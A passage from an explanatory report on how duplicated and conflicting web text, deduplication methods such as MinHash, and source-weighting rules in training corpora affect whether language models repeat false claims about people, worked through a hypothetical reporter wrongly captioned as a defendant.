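But the repair was incomplete. The researchers also asked the models a series of yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, then applied a fixed rule to the answers to pick one of eight cities. When false statements had replaced the true ones, the repaired models' answers led to the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models with the same later training but no false statements in their earlier training reached 88.4%. When the false statements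 had appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to the mix of pages about Keller, the repaired models scored 82.7%.

None of these experiments trained a model on plain denials, such as "Anna Keller was not the defendant". The corrected bushfire posts instead stated what had happened. A denial puts her name next to the accusation again, so it could conceivably strengthen the association it is meant to break. A publisher would probably be safer writing "Anna Keller covered the trial for her newspaper".

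### Repetition against credibility in a prompt

Retrieval creates the same conflict when a search returns both versions. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting details about fictional people, places and organisations. Each table named an invented source, and the model had to choose between the two details. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. All the models tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

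Repetition could reverse the models' preference for the government source. When the prompt contained one table from a government agency and two identical tables from the same social media user, all 13 models preferred the social media version. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, although the second copy added no evidence. The number of copies mattered much more than the number of users supporting them. Two identical tables from different users had a similar effect to two from the same user, but when the researchers named both users above a single table, the average shift was only about 6 points and the models still preferred the government version.

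Telling models to consider the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Training one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. These experiments tested text in the prompt, so they don't show that repetition outweighs credibility during training. The models also had to choose between short answers without reasoning first.

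A clear label can help a model recognise a correction in its prompt. Gracia showed the five models the original and corrected versions of each EU law side by side. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. With labels that gave the dates and identified the correction, those four models chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest model 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but a product could do something similar by keeping each page's date and any correction notice in the text it gives the model.

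### Keller's 120 captions and three corrections

The prediction for Keller depends on the question, because different questions draw on different pages.

| Question, with search off | Pages that compete | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was Anna Keller the defendant in the fraud trial? | 120 captions against three corrections | Yes |
| Who is Anna Keller? | 120 captions against those of her 300 reports that kept their bylines | A reporter, if most of the bylines survived |
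| Who was the defendant in the fraud trial? | 120 captions against all the coverage that names the real defendant | The real defendant, if that coverage is larger |

The prediction is clearest for the question that names both Keller and the trial. The captions account for 98% of the pages that directly address it, they all agree, and the corrections have no advantage in source or style. Even at the 8:3 ratio that the K2 team's weights would produce, the false version would still be 73% of the text. That share falls between those of the two mixtures in which Krestnikov's models preferred the false answer in 72% and 90% of pairs. Those results come from small models doing mathematics, so they don't predict how often a commercial assistant would accuse her.

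For the open question of who Keller is, counting pages may underestimate the captions' influence. A byline only implies that she is a reporter, while the caption directly calls her a defendant, and Slocum and colleagues found that direct statements made claims easier to implant. But 300 varied reports may connect her name with journalism more broadly than one repeated sentence connects it with the crime.

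When search is on, the pages it returns matter more than the ratio in the training corpus. If the search returned four copies of the caption and one unlabelled correction, the model would probably give the false answer. It would be more likely to answer correctly if the search returned only the correction or clearly marked it as newer.

All these predictions assume that the model has retained at least the false version. By the earlier estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters might not retain it if it was trained on several trillion tokens, and the 40:1 ratio would then hardly affect its answer. If the model still called Keller a defendant, the cause would more likely be role reversal or invention.

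## Removing duplicate text

Deduplication is the most direct way to reduce the imbalance between 120 false captions and three corrections. How well it works depends on what the software counts as a duplicate. A rule that is too narrow leaves most of the captions in the corpus, while one that is too broad may delete a correction because it resembles the error, or one person's page because it resembles someone else's. Most pipelines combine several methods.

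### Identical documents

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always produce the same number, so the software records each document's number and drops any later document whose number is already on record. This removes repeat crawls of an unchanged page and exact mirrors of a Wikipedia article.

Changing one character of a text changes its hash, so exact comparison keeps every edited copy. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two news texts that differ only in their opening, "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one and "(AP)" in the other. RealNews, a corpus of 31 million news articles, was deduplicated by hashing only the first 100 characters of each article. That method would miss this pair too, and it could delete an unrelated article that started with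 the same standard introduction.

Storing a number for every document takes a lot of memory, so many pipelines use a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions assign each document a few positions in the row, and the software sets those bits to 1. If all of a new document's bits are already 1, the software treats it as a copy. Other documents may have set those bits, so the software occasionally drops a document that isn't a copy. The pipeline in *K2-V2* removed its 17% of exact duplicates this way. The K2 team designed its filter to wrongly drop about one new document in 1,000.

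### Repeated passages

Lee and colleagues found copied text inside otherwise different documents by using a suffix array, the same kind of sorted list that makes an open corpus searchable. Identical passages are next to each other in the list, so one scan finds every repetition. Wherever two documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens, the software deleted it from one of them and kept the rest of that document. Sorting C4, a 350-gigabyte web corpus, took under 12 hours on one large machine, and the deletion took less than another hour.

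The method removed 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews. It removed only 0.8% from a collection of single sentences from news sites, although 4.9% of the entries had near-duplicates, because 90% of the entries were shorter than 50 tokens. The method would miss a 25-token caption about Keller for the same reason, unless the text around it was identical too.

Lee and colleagues inspected 25-token matches by hand and found no false positives, but doubled the minimum length to 50 tokens to be safe. A minimum of 25 would catch more captions, though a single edit in the middle of a caption would still split it into runs that are too short to match.

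They also warn that this method could remove only the attribution, because the text that documents share is often the text that credits a source. Suppose Keller's newspaper ends each of her 300 reports with the same 60-token note giving her name, her job and the courts she covers. The software would delete 299 of the notes but keep the shorter captions, so the corpus would lose most of the text that directly describes her as a reporter and still contain all the text that describes her as a defendant.

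### Repeated paragraphs and lines

Developers can also apply hashing or a Bloom filter to each paragraph or line. This can catch the caption if the extractor left it on its own line. Only one copy with the agency's exact wording would remain, but a version in which a site changed a word would remain too.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested several line filters while building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. These would have had different effects on text about Keller:

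- One filter kept a single random copy of each repeated line. It would delete "By Anna Keller" from all but one of her reports.
- Another deleted repeated lines only if they had at least 10 words. It would spare the byline and still remove most of the identical captions.
- A third looked for three repeated lines in a row and treated every number as 0. On a records site, three lines with an offence, a court and a date in figures could match for two different people, so one of them would lose those details.

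These filters removed 78% to 85% of the tokens left by an earlier round of deduplication. Penedo and colleagues adopted none of them, because models trained on the remaining text scored lower on benchmarks.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares methods of building training corpora, uses a modified Bloom filter that checks each document against all the text processed so far, rather than against one other document at a time. A page can then count as a duplicate even if no other single page resembles it. The filter could remove a short profile of Keller that reuses sentences from her newspaper's website, a conference programme and a press release.

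### Near-duplicate documents

Finding edited copies requires a measure of similarity. The usual method, MinHash, first breaks each document into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a few words. With five-word shingles, "Anna Keller left the court on Monday" has three: "Anna Keller left the court", "Keller left the court on" and "left the court on Monday". The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

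s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two documents' sets of shingles. Documents with the same shingles score 1, and documents with none in common score 0.

Computing this for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier web corpus, sets out the steps:

1. A hash function turns every shingle in a document into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number.
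2. The software repeats this with many different hash functions. The resulting list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.
3. It divides the signature into b buckets of r numbers each.
4. Two documents match if all r numbers are the same in at least one bucket.

This works because every shingle in the two documents is equally likely to get the smallest number. The documents agree on that number only if they share the shingle, which happens with probability s. All the numbers in a bucket therefore agree with probability s^r. The chance that no bucket agrees is (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance of a match is:

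P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

FineWeb uses five-word shingles and 112 hash functions in 14 buckets of 8, so r is 8 and b is 14 (some papers swap the two letters). Penedo and colleagues calculate that two documents with a similarity of 0.7 have a 56% chance of matching. The chance rises to 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85.

### Two women and one false story

Suppose a people-search site has one page for Anna Keller the reporter and another for Anna Keller the burglar. Each page has 300 words, and therefore 296 shingles. The pages differ in six words, such as the age, the street and the result of a criminal records search. Each changed word alters the five shingles that contain it, so 30 shingles on each page differ and 266 are the same. (This assumes that the changed words are at least five words apart and that no shingle occurs twice.) The two pages together have 266 + 30 + 30 = 326 different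 shingles, so s is 266/326, or about 0.82, and the formula gives a 95% chance of a match. If they match, the software would delete one woman's page as a copy of the other's. If it keeps the burglar's page, that will be the only page left from that site for an Anna Keller.

Now suppose that two news sites publish the same false 300-word story about the reporter, with 12 separate words changed. The copies share 236 shingles and each has 60 that the other lacks, so s is 236/356, or about 0.66. The chance of a match is 41%, so both copies are more likely than not to stay in the corpus.

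By this measure, two pages about different people are more alike than two versions of one false story, and more precise settings don't help. The table shows the results for both cases under the settings of three corpora, with tokens treated as words for RefinedWeb. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, uses MinHash only to find candidates, then calculates their exact similarity and requires at least 0.80.

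| Corpus | Settings | The two women's pages match | The two false stories match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb | Five-word shingles, 14 buckets of 8 | 95% | 41% |
| RefinedWeb | Five-token shingles, 450 buckets of 20 | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| SomaliWeb | Three-word shingles, 16 buckets of 4, then the exact check | Over 99.9% | Never, because s is 0.78 |

Longer shingles lower both similarities. With 13-word shingles, the women's pages would score 0.57 and the stories 0.30. *K2-V2* uses sequences of 13, after lowercasing the text and removing punctuation. If those are sequences of words, its pipeline is less likely to merge the two women's pages than one with five-word shingles and the same threshold, but would also keep more versions of the false story.

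Similar mistakes occur in real corpora. Lee and colleagues show two Wikipedia pages that their software matched as near-duplicates, although one is about an award for the most impactful television character and the other is about an award for the best actor in a negative role. The pages share a template, and they matched even though the software also required a score above 0.8 on edit similarity, which measures how few changes would turn one text into the other.

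Some developers remove templated pages on purpose. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026), which covers Wikipedias in South Slavic languages, uses MinHash to find and delete templated or low-effort articles. Short biographies of little-known people often follow a template, so this filtering could delete the only article about someone.

### How matches form clusters

The 41% figure applies to one pair of stories, but pipelines group matches into clusters. In FineWeb, if stories A and B both match C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. Suppose a corrected story has a 41% chance of matching each of ten false versions. If those chances were independent, it would match at least one 99.5% of the time. A widely copied false story is therefore likely to be in the same cluster as its correction, and the pipeline keeps only one document from each cluster.

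Most clusters are small. In C4, Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million clusters of just two documents and 280 with more than 5,000. The largest had 250,933. *K2-V2* describes the smallest clusters as mostly copies with slight differences in formatting or wording. The edited staff lists in somewhat larger clusters matter more for claims about people, because deleting the older versions can remove an outdated job title.

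FineWeb also limits each cluster to a single snapshot, because it ran MinHash on each of the 96 snapshots separately. A page that stayed online for years could remain in the corpus once per snapshot, so the false story about Keller could appear repeatedly even if each snapshot kept only one copy.

### Comparison by meaning

All these methods compare wording, so they miss heavy paraphrases. To compare meaning, developers turn each document into a vector with a model, then delete documents whose vectors are very close together. Schelpe names SemDeDup and D4 as methods that compare meaning. They might match "Keller stood trial for fraud" and "the accused in the fraud case, Anna Keller" as the same claim.

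These methods could also mistake a correction for a copy of the error. Both articles concern the same woman, trial and photograph, and her role is a small part of each, so their vectors may be nearly as close as those of two false versions. This is an inference from how the methods work, since they have not been tested on corrections about people.

Comparing vectors also takes a lot of computation. In the conference talk *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) considers the amount too great for a corpus of trillions of tokens. A developer could compare only pages that mention a particular person, but would first have to know whom to look for.

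### Which copy survives

Suppose 120 sites run the same story with the false caption, three more have corrected it in place, and all 123 pages form one cluster. The rule for choosing which page to keep then determines whether the corpus contains the error or the correction.

| Rule | Corpus | When the correction survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | FineWeb | In 3 cases out of 123, or 2.4% |
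| Longest document | SomaliWeb | If a site added a correction notice that made its page the longest |
| Latest crawl | Olmo 3 | If the crawler visited a corrected page last |
| Curated source first, then newest | K2 | If a corrected page is the newest, since all 123 are ordinary web pages |

Keeping the longest document favours corrections that add a notice over those that only delete a false caption. Lee and colleagues' examples of near-duplicates include two copies of a Reuters report about motorcyclists, one of which starts with a photo caption. If the rest of the text was the same, this rule would keep the copy with the caption. In the same way, it would keep a false caption above a correct story about a trial, even if another copy had the caption removed.

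Keeping the newest copy of a page helps when the publisher has updated it, for instance after an acquittal. But if another site republishes the original story a year later, the newest copy is the uncorrected one.

The preference for curated sources in *K2-V2* can also preserve errors. The corpus contains Wikipedia text from late 2023 and web pages from as late as July 2024. Suppose Wikipedia's editors corrected an error in a biography in March 2024, and the crawler found the corrected article on a mirror site in June. If the pipeline matched the two versions as duplicates, it would keep the older, false one because it came from the curated source.

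A pipeline can label duplicates at this stage instead of deleting them. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese web pages that keeps one random document per cluster, but it also offers a tool that can keep every document and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size. A developer could use those labels to prefer pages with correction notices, or to have a person review clusters containing conflicting claims about someone.

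### Effects on copied output

In an early experiment on deduplication and memorization, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated 50-token passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data.

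| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated 50-token passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one pass, copying fell about tenfold with the first method and fourteenfold with the second. After two passes, it fell about sixfold and ninefold. A second pass shows the model every remaining document again, which may partly explain why the reductions were smaller.

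The deduplicated models still copied more when the researchers gave them the start of a passage that had duplicates in the original C4. Carlini and colleagues tested the same family of models and also found that deduplication reduced memorization without eliminating it. They suggest that no method fast enough for a corpus of this size can find every duplicate.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) studied attacks that recover private text from a model. The attacker makes the model write a large amount of text, then uses statistical tests to pick out passages that probably came from the training data. The researchers had two of Lee and colleagues' models write a million texts each. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data. The one trained without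 repeated 50-token passages reproduced 68,090, about 95% fewer.

The effect is large partly because a passage with 10 copies in the training data came up about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. This growth is much steeper than the logarithmic curve in Carlini and colleagues' work, but Kandpal and colleagues used a different measure, which was how often each passage appeared when the models wrote without a prompt.

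Deduplication also weakened two of the three statistical tests. The third worked almost as well as before, so an attacker could still recognise many of the training passages that the deduplicated model reproduced. The study counted only exact copies, and the researchers say that detecting texts with the same meaning but different wording is an open problem.

### Passages that survive their own deletion

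A model may reproduce a passage even if every exact copy has been deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, and it produced the next 25 exactly for 151,598 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

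A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, reduced this to about 1%. The researchers picked a few of the remaining passages at random and found near-duplicates of each in the corpus. After the strictest filtering, many of the passages left were predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Using the strict filter on the Keller caption would also cut passages out of correct coverage, because her own reports contain ordinary phrases such as "the defendant in the trial". The exact filter would leave her reports intact but miss every edited caption.

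Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can piece a text together from damaged copies. They made up to 2,000 versions of a text, replacing about half the tokens in each with random ones, and trained existing models further on them. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original, though none of the versions contained it intact.

### False claims about people remain unmeasured

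All these experiments measured word-for-word output, mostly long passages, so a tenfold fall in copying doesn't mean a tenfold fall in false accusations. If a model had written "Anna Keller was the defendant in a fraud trial", that sentence alone would have been too short to count in Lee and colleagues' test or Kandpal and colleagues'.

Developers mostly choose deduplication methods by benchmark scores. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) compared four combinations of methods, and the average scores ranged from 47.8% to 49.2%. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, language understanding and common sense, but not whether a model makes false claims about people, such as calling a court reporter a criminal.

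The likely effect on false claims depends on their cause. If a model repeats a false story that many sites copied in full, removing the copies should help, provided that the version kept isn't the false one. If a model merges people who share a name, removing duplicates could help or hurt. Reducing 200 records pages about the burglar to a few would give her less weight relative to the reporter, but the software could also delete the reporter's page as a copy of the burglar's.

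Role reversal doesn't require any false text, so removing duplicates may do little to prevent it, and losing repeated bylines could make it worse.

Researchers could run a direct test by training two small models, one on a corpus with its duplicates and one on the same corpus without them. They would then ask both models neutral questions about real and invented court reporters and count the accusations in each model's answers.

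## Deciding how much repetition to keep

Removing duplicates weakens widely copied claims, whether they are true or false. If forty pages give someone's correct job title and a pipeline keeps only one, the model has much less to learn from. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep some repetition, or even add it. They rely on a theory that attributes invented facts to information that is rare or missing in the training data.

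### Why missing facts lead to invented ones

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some models have to produce false statements even if their training data contains no errors. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, it puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a corpus indicates how often new text will state a fact that the corpus lacks.

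The proof also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements, so if a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with about the same probability, that probability matches their average frequency in real text.

A calibrated model therefore gives unseen statements some probability, roughly as much as the missing facts have in real text. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. With at least 99% probability, the result is:

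H ≥ M − C − 300 · F / W − 7 / √n

Kalai and Vempala showed that a model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data, minus the model's miscalibration. This approximation holds if the corpus is large and possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. They found no similar statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when those facts tend to appear more than once.

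They mention deduplication as one reason why facts appear only once in a web corpus, but the theorem doesn't imply that deleting copies makes a model invent more. It uses the number of facts that appear once only to estimate how many other facts are missing from the corpus. A model could remember every fact that appears once and the bound would still hold, because its errors would concern facts it had never seen. Deleting or adding copies of a page doesn't change which facts the corpus contains. The proof also assumes that each document is an independent draw from the same source, which is no longer true after deduplication.

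A better argument for keeping copies comes from the Hubble experiment, in which the models barely retained biographies that appeared only once.

As Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*, the theory also defines truth only by the source of the training data, so anything that source contains counts as a fact. Under this definition, a model that repeats the agency's false caption about Anna Keller would not be hallucinating, which limits the theory's use for false claims about people.

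### A birthday example

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. The share of single-occurrence facts, s, is then 20%. For each person there are 364 wrong dates, so the bound is:

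error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of statements and δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. The two middle terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time if users asked about the same mix of people as in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate below about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. The bound is much weaker for small datasets, falling to 7.7% with one million statements and the same 20% share.

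A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which developers have not yet trained into assistants. Their lower bound on errors assumes error-free training data, and they expect real data to produce more errors.

The theory explains why a model might invent Keller's birthday, which may appear nowhere in the corpus, but not why it would get her job wrong, since her byline appears on 300 reports.

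### Repeating biographies on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025; journal version February 2026) tested the theory on real models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on film records that each listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

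They then kept that share fixed and deliberately made the models miscalibrated by counting some records twice. Duplicating about 6% of the records halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Duplicating all of them had no effect, because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

In a more realistic test, researchers fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date and an employer. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training for the smallest model, T5-Small, its hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

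That figure doesn't apply to all four models. In the two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Repeating biographies both early and late didn't help any of the models. GPT-2 has the same basic design as K2 and most other current language models, so its results are probably the better guide.

Miao and Kearns describe the reduction in hallucination as significant in 6 of 8 settings, but the test they report compares the models' calibration before and after the repetition, not their hallucination rates. It shows that repetition changed how the models distributed their confidence, but not that the reduction in hallucination was significant.

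How Miao and Kearns measured hallucination matters even more for claims about people. The 40% reduction was in biographies that the model wrote without a prompt. They also tested direct recall, using prompts such as a name followed by "'s birthday is". After the repetition, accuracy on these prompts stayed roughly level, while it kept improving slowly in the model trained without repetition. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model more confident about the repeated biographies, so it generates them more often and guesses less. This lowers the error rate when the prompt doesn't specify a person, but the benefit may not extend to a user who asks about Keller.

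Das and Srivastava provide some theoretical support for this explanation. They prove that the hallucination rate depends on how often a model produces statements that are absent from its training data. Miscalibration lowers that rate only if it makes the model produce such statements less often.

The experiments also involved fine-tuning, so they don't show what repetition would do during the first stage of training, on trillions of tokens. Every training statement was treated as true, so repetition could not strengthen an error. Miao and Kearns chose the biographies to repeat at random. They suggest that repeating facts that appear only once would work better, but they haven't tested this. On web text, that method would also repeat false statements that appear once.

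### What repetition costs

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating a small part of the training data made models worse at predicting new text. The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm from repetition in computing power. The researchers trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the other 10% from a smaller set of repeated documents. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied only the number of repeats.

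At the worst number of repeats, the models' prediction error was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. These increases matter because even small improvements in prediction take a lot of computing. The largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition using 67% of the computing power. The exact percentage is uncertain because it depends on a curve the researchers fitted to six training runs.

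The harm peaked at a middle number of repeats because the repeated set got smaller as the number of repeats rose. A large set repeated a few times is close to ordinary training, and a model can memorize a tiny set repeated thousands of times without using much of its capacity. In between, the set is large enough to take up capacity and repeated often enough to distort what the model learns. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens.

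The worst number of repeats, R, fell as the number of parameters, P, rose:

R ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × P^(−0.96)

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 7 repeats, which is within the range of weights that the K2 team used. For K2, with 70 billion parameters, it gives less than one, which is impossible. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that the formula isn't an exact guide for very large models. They also cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that repeating a whole corpus up to about four times was nearly as good as using new text.

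Repetition may also reduce a model's ability to find new correct answers. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained two open models to propose materials and changes to DNA sequences. The models found more correct answers that were absent from their training data when more of the training examples were one of a kind. They also made more false proposals in a test on unseen materials from the same database as the training data. Training on the same examples three or five times removed the gain in new correct answers.

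This trade-off is much worse for facts about people. Under Uzunoglu and colleagues' formula, a model whose guesses are right half the time makes one discovery for each hallucination. For unseen birthdays, the ratio would be 1 to 364. Chemistry makes some untested materials more plausible than others, but a model can't use any similar rule to infer whether a stranger has a criminal record. A developer might therefore reasonably treat scientific text and text about people differently.

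These drawbacks matter when a developer chooses one rule for the whole corpus, but they don't settle what to do with the Keller caption. At 25 tokens each, its 120 copies total 3,000 tokens, far too few to affect a model's general ability.

### One false caption against one correction

Suppose a pipeline groups the 120 false captions together and the three corrections together, then keeps one text from each group. The false version's share of these texts falls from 98% to 50%. Each version now appears once, so frequency does not favour the correction.

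The model may then retain neither the accusation nor the correction. It could still learn Keller's job from her reports if they kept their bylines. But if it associated her name with fraud because of the trials she covered, then without the correction it would have no direct statement to the contrary.

Adding random repetition, as in Miao and Kearns's experiment, wouldn't help the correction either. If a developer repeated 5% of texts after deduplication, they would have a 4.75% chance of repeating only the false caption and the same chance of repeating only the correction. Without deduplication, the developer would repeat six of the 120 captions on average, and would repeat none of the three corrections 86% of the time (0.95³).

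### Rules for setting the number of copies

Most developers keep some duplicates but not all of them. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) notes that removing large groups of duplicates helps models, but that removing too many can harm them, probably because the number of copies carries some useful information. It describes two common compromises. One is to stop deduplicating early, as in DataComp-LM's pipeline, which keeps roughly one copy of a document in each shard (a section of the corpus that the software processes separately). The other is to keep a single copy and then repeat it according to how many copies there were originally.

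The table shows how some of these rules would affect the Keller texts. The cap of five is an invented example, and the shard figures assume that copies are spread at random over ten shards.

| Rule | False captions | Corrections | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every copy | 120 | 3 | 98% |
| Keep one copy | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Keep at most five copies | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Keep one copy per shard | 10 | 2.7 on average | 79% |
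| Use K2's weights | 8 | 3 | 73% |

The shard rule depends on an arbitrary technical choice, the number of shards. With 100 shards instead of ten, about 70 captions would remain, and the share that are false would rise to 96%.

*K2-V2* gives higher weights to documents with more copies, up to 10 for those with more than 1,000. *Fine PT-PT Web* also gives larger groups of copies higher weights, but caps the weights of very large groups because these often contain spam or standard wording.

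*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, criticises weights like K2's for favouring the most-copied pages, which the corpus's developers found were generally of lower quality. They measured how often their quality filters removed pages from groups of duplicates of each size. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters removed an above-average share of both unique pages and the most-copied ones. The developers gave a weight of 10 to the group size with the lowest removal rate, 1 to sizes with above-average removal rates, and intermediate weights to the rest.

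This rule is more careful, but it still doesn't measure accuracy. The filters check features such as repeated words and lines that end without punctuation, so a well-written false caption passes as easily as its correction. A group of 120 copies could get a higher or a lower weight than a group of three.

### Copies and independent sources

Independent sources are evidence that more than one person checked a claim, while copies are evidence only of its popularity. Suppose news agencies name the wrong person in one caption out of 100. If three agencies identify the defendant independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. If 120 websites copy one agency's caption, the chance that they are all wrong is still one in 100.

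Models don't seem to distinguish repetition from independent confirmation on their own, judging by Schuster and colleagues' experiment with repeated tables in a prompt. A developer who wants independent confirmation to count for more would have to build that into the weights.

Under such a rule, the 120 captions would count as one source. The three corrections would also count as one, because they all come from the same agency, so the result would again be one against one. But a record of where both texts came from would also show that the agency had withdrawn its own claim, so the developer could give the caption a weight of zero. If four other reporters had attended the trial and named the real defendant, their articles would count as four more sources against the caption.

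The difficulty is deciding what counts as one source. If the rule counts publishers, Keller's 300 reports shrink to a single source because they all appeared in the same newspaper. But she wrote them on separate occasions, and an error in one byline would not automatically recur in the next. It makes more sense to count the occasions on which someone established the claim separately. Several people-search sites that copy one court record would then count as one source, even if the record is correct. (How far to trust that source is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

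The number of near-duplicate groups is a rough count of independent sources, since pages with nearly the same wording usually have a common origin. The count will be too high if websites paraphrase an agency's story, because each paraphrase may look like a new source. Credit lines and publication dates can help connect the paraphrases, but only if the extractor kept that information.

### Tests on facts about people

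None of these rules has a published test showing that it reduces false claims about real people. The FineWeb2 team compared models trained on data from before and after deduplication in nine languages, but used general benchmarks. Results generally improved with deduplication, and reweighting usually improved them further. The K2 team chose its weights by judgement and small preliminary experiments. Nobody seems to have tested weighting by independent sources.

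Miao and Kearns provide the closest evidence, since they measured whether biographical details were correct. Their models learned faster and hallucinated less when more of the biographies appeared several times, which is some evidence against keeping only one copy of everything. However, every training set had 10,000 examples, so those with more repetition covered fewer people, whereas a web corpus can keep duplicates without dropping anyone.

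Pythia's developers trained one set of models on a corpus called The Pile and a matching set on a deduplicated version, so anyone could compare the two sets by asking them the same questions about people. But *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that both sets trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the deduplicated corpus has only about 207 billion. The deduplicated models therefore went through their corpus about 1.45 times and saw much of it twice. If both sets made equally many false claims, this extra repetition could be the reason.

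## Filtering and labelling text by source

Counting independent sources does not show how far to trust each one. Developers can take four measures before training, each of which needs different information. They can act on how far they trust the sources by excluding sites, choosing pages with a quality classifier or labelling text with its source. They can also remove personal data, which limits what a page reveals about someone whether or not the page is accurate.

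| Measure | What the developer does | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluding or down-weighting sites | Drops a site's pages, or uses them less often | Each page's web address and a judgement about the site |
| Quality classifier | Scores the text of each page and keeps the best | Examples that someone has rated, but no source |
| Removing personal data | Replaces details such as email addresses or names | Fixed patterns, or software that recognises the details |
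| Labelling | Keeps the text and puts its source beside it | A reliable record of where each page came from |

### Excluding or down-weighting sites

Blocking arrest-record and people-search sites removes most of the text about the other Anna Keller's burglary, so the model is less likely to treat the two women as one person. Nobody has to check individual pages, but the block also removes accurate records.

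The false caption and the correction both ran on ordinary news sites, and a weight for a whole site applies equally to its errors and its corrections. If the developer gives all these sites a fifth of the normal weight, the 120 captions count as 24 and the three corrections as 0.6, so the ratio is still 40 to 1.

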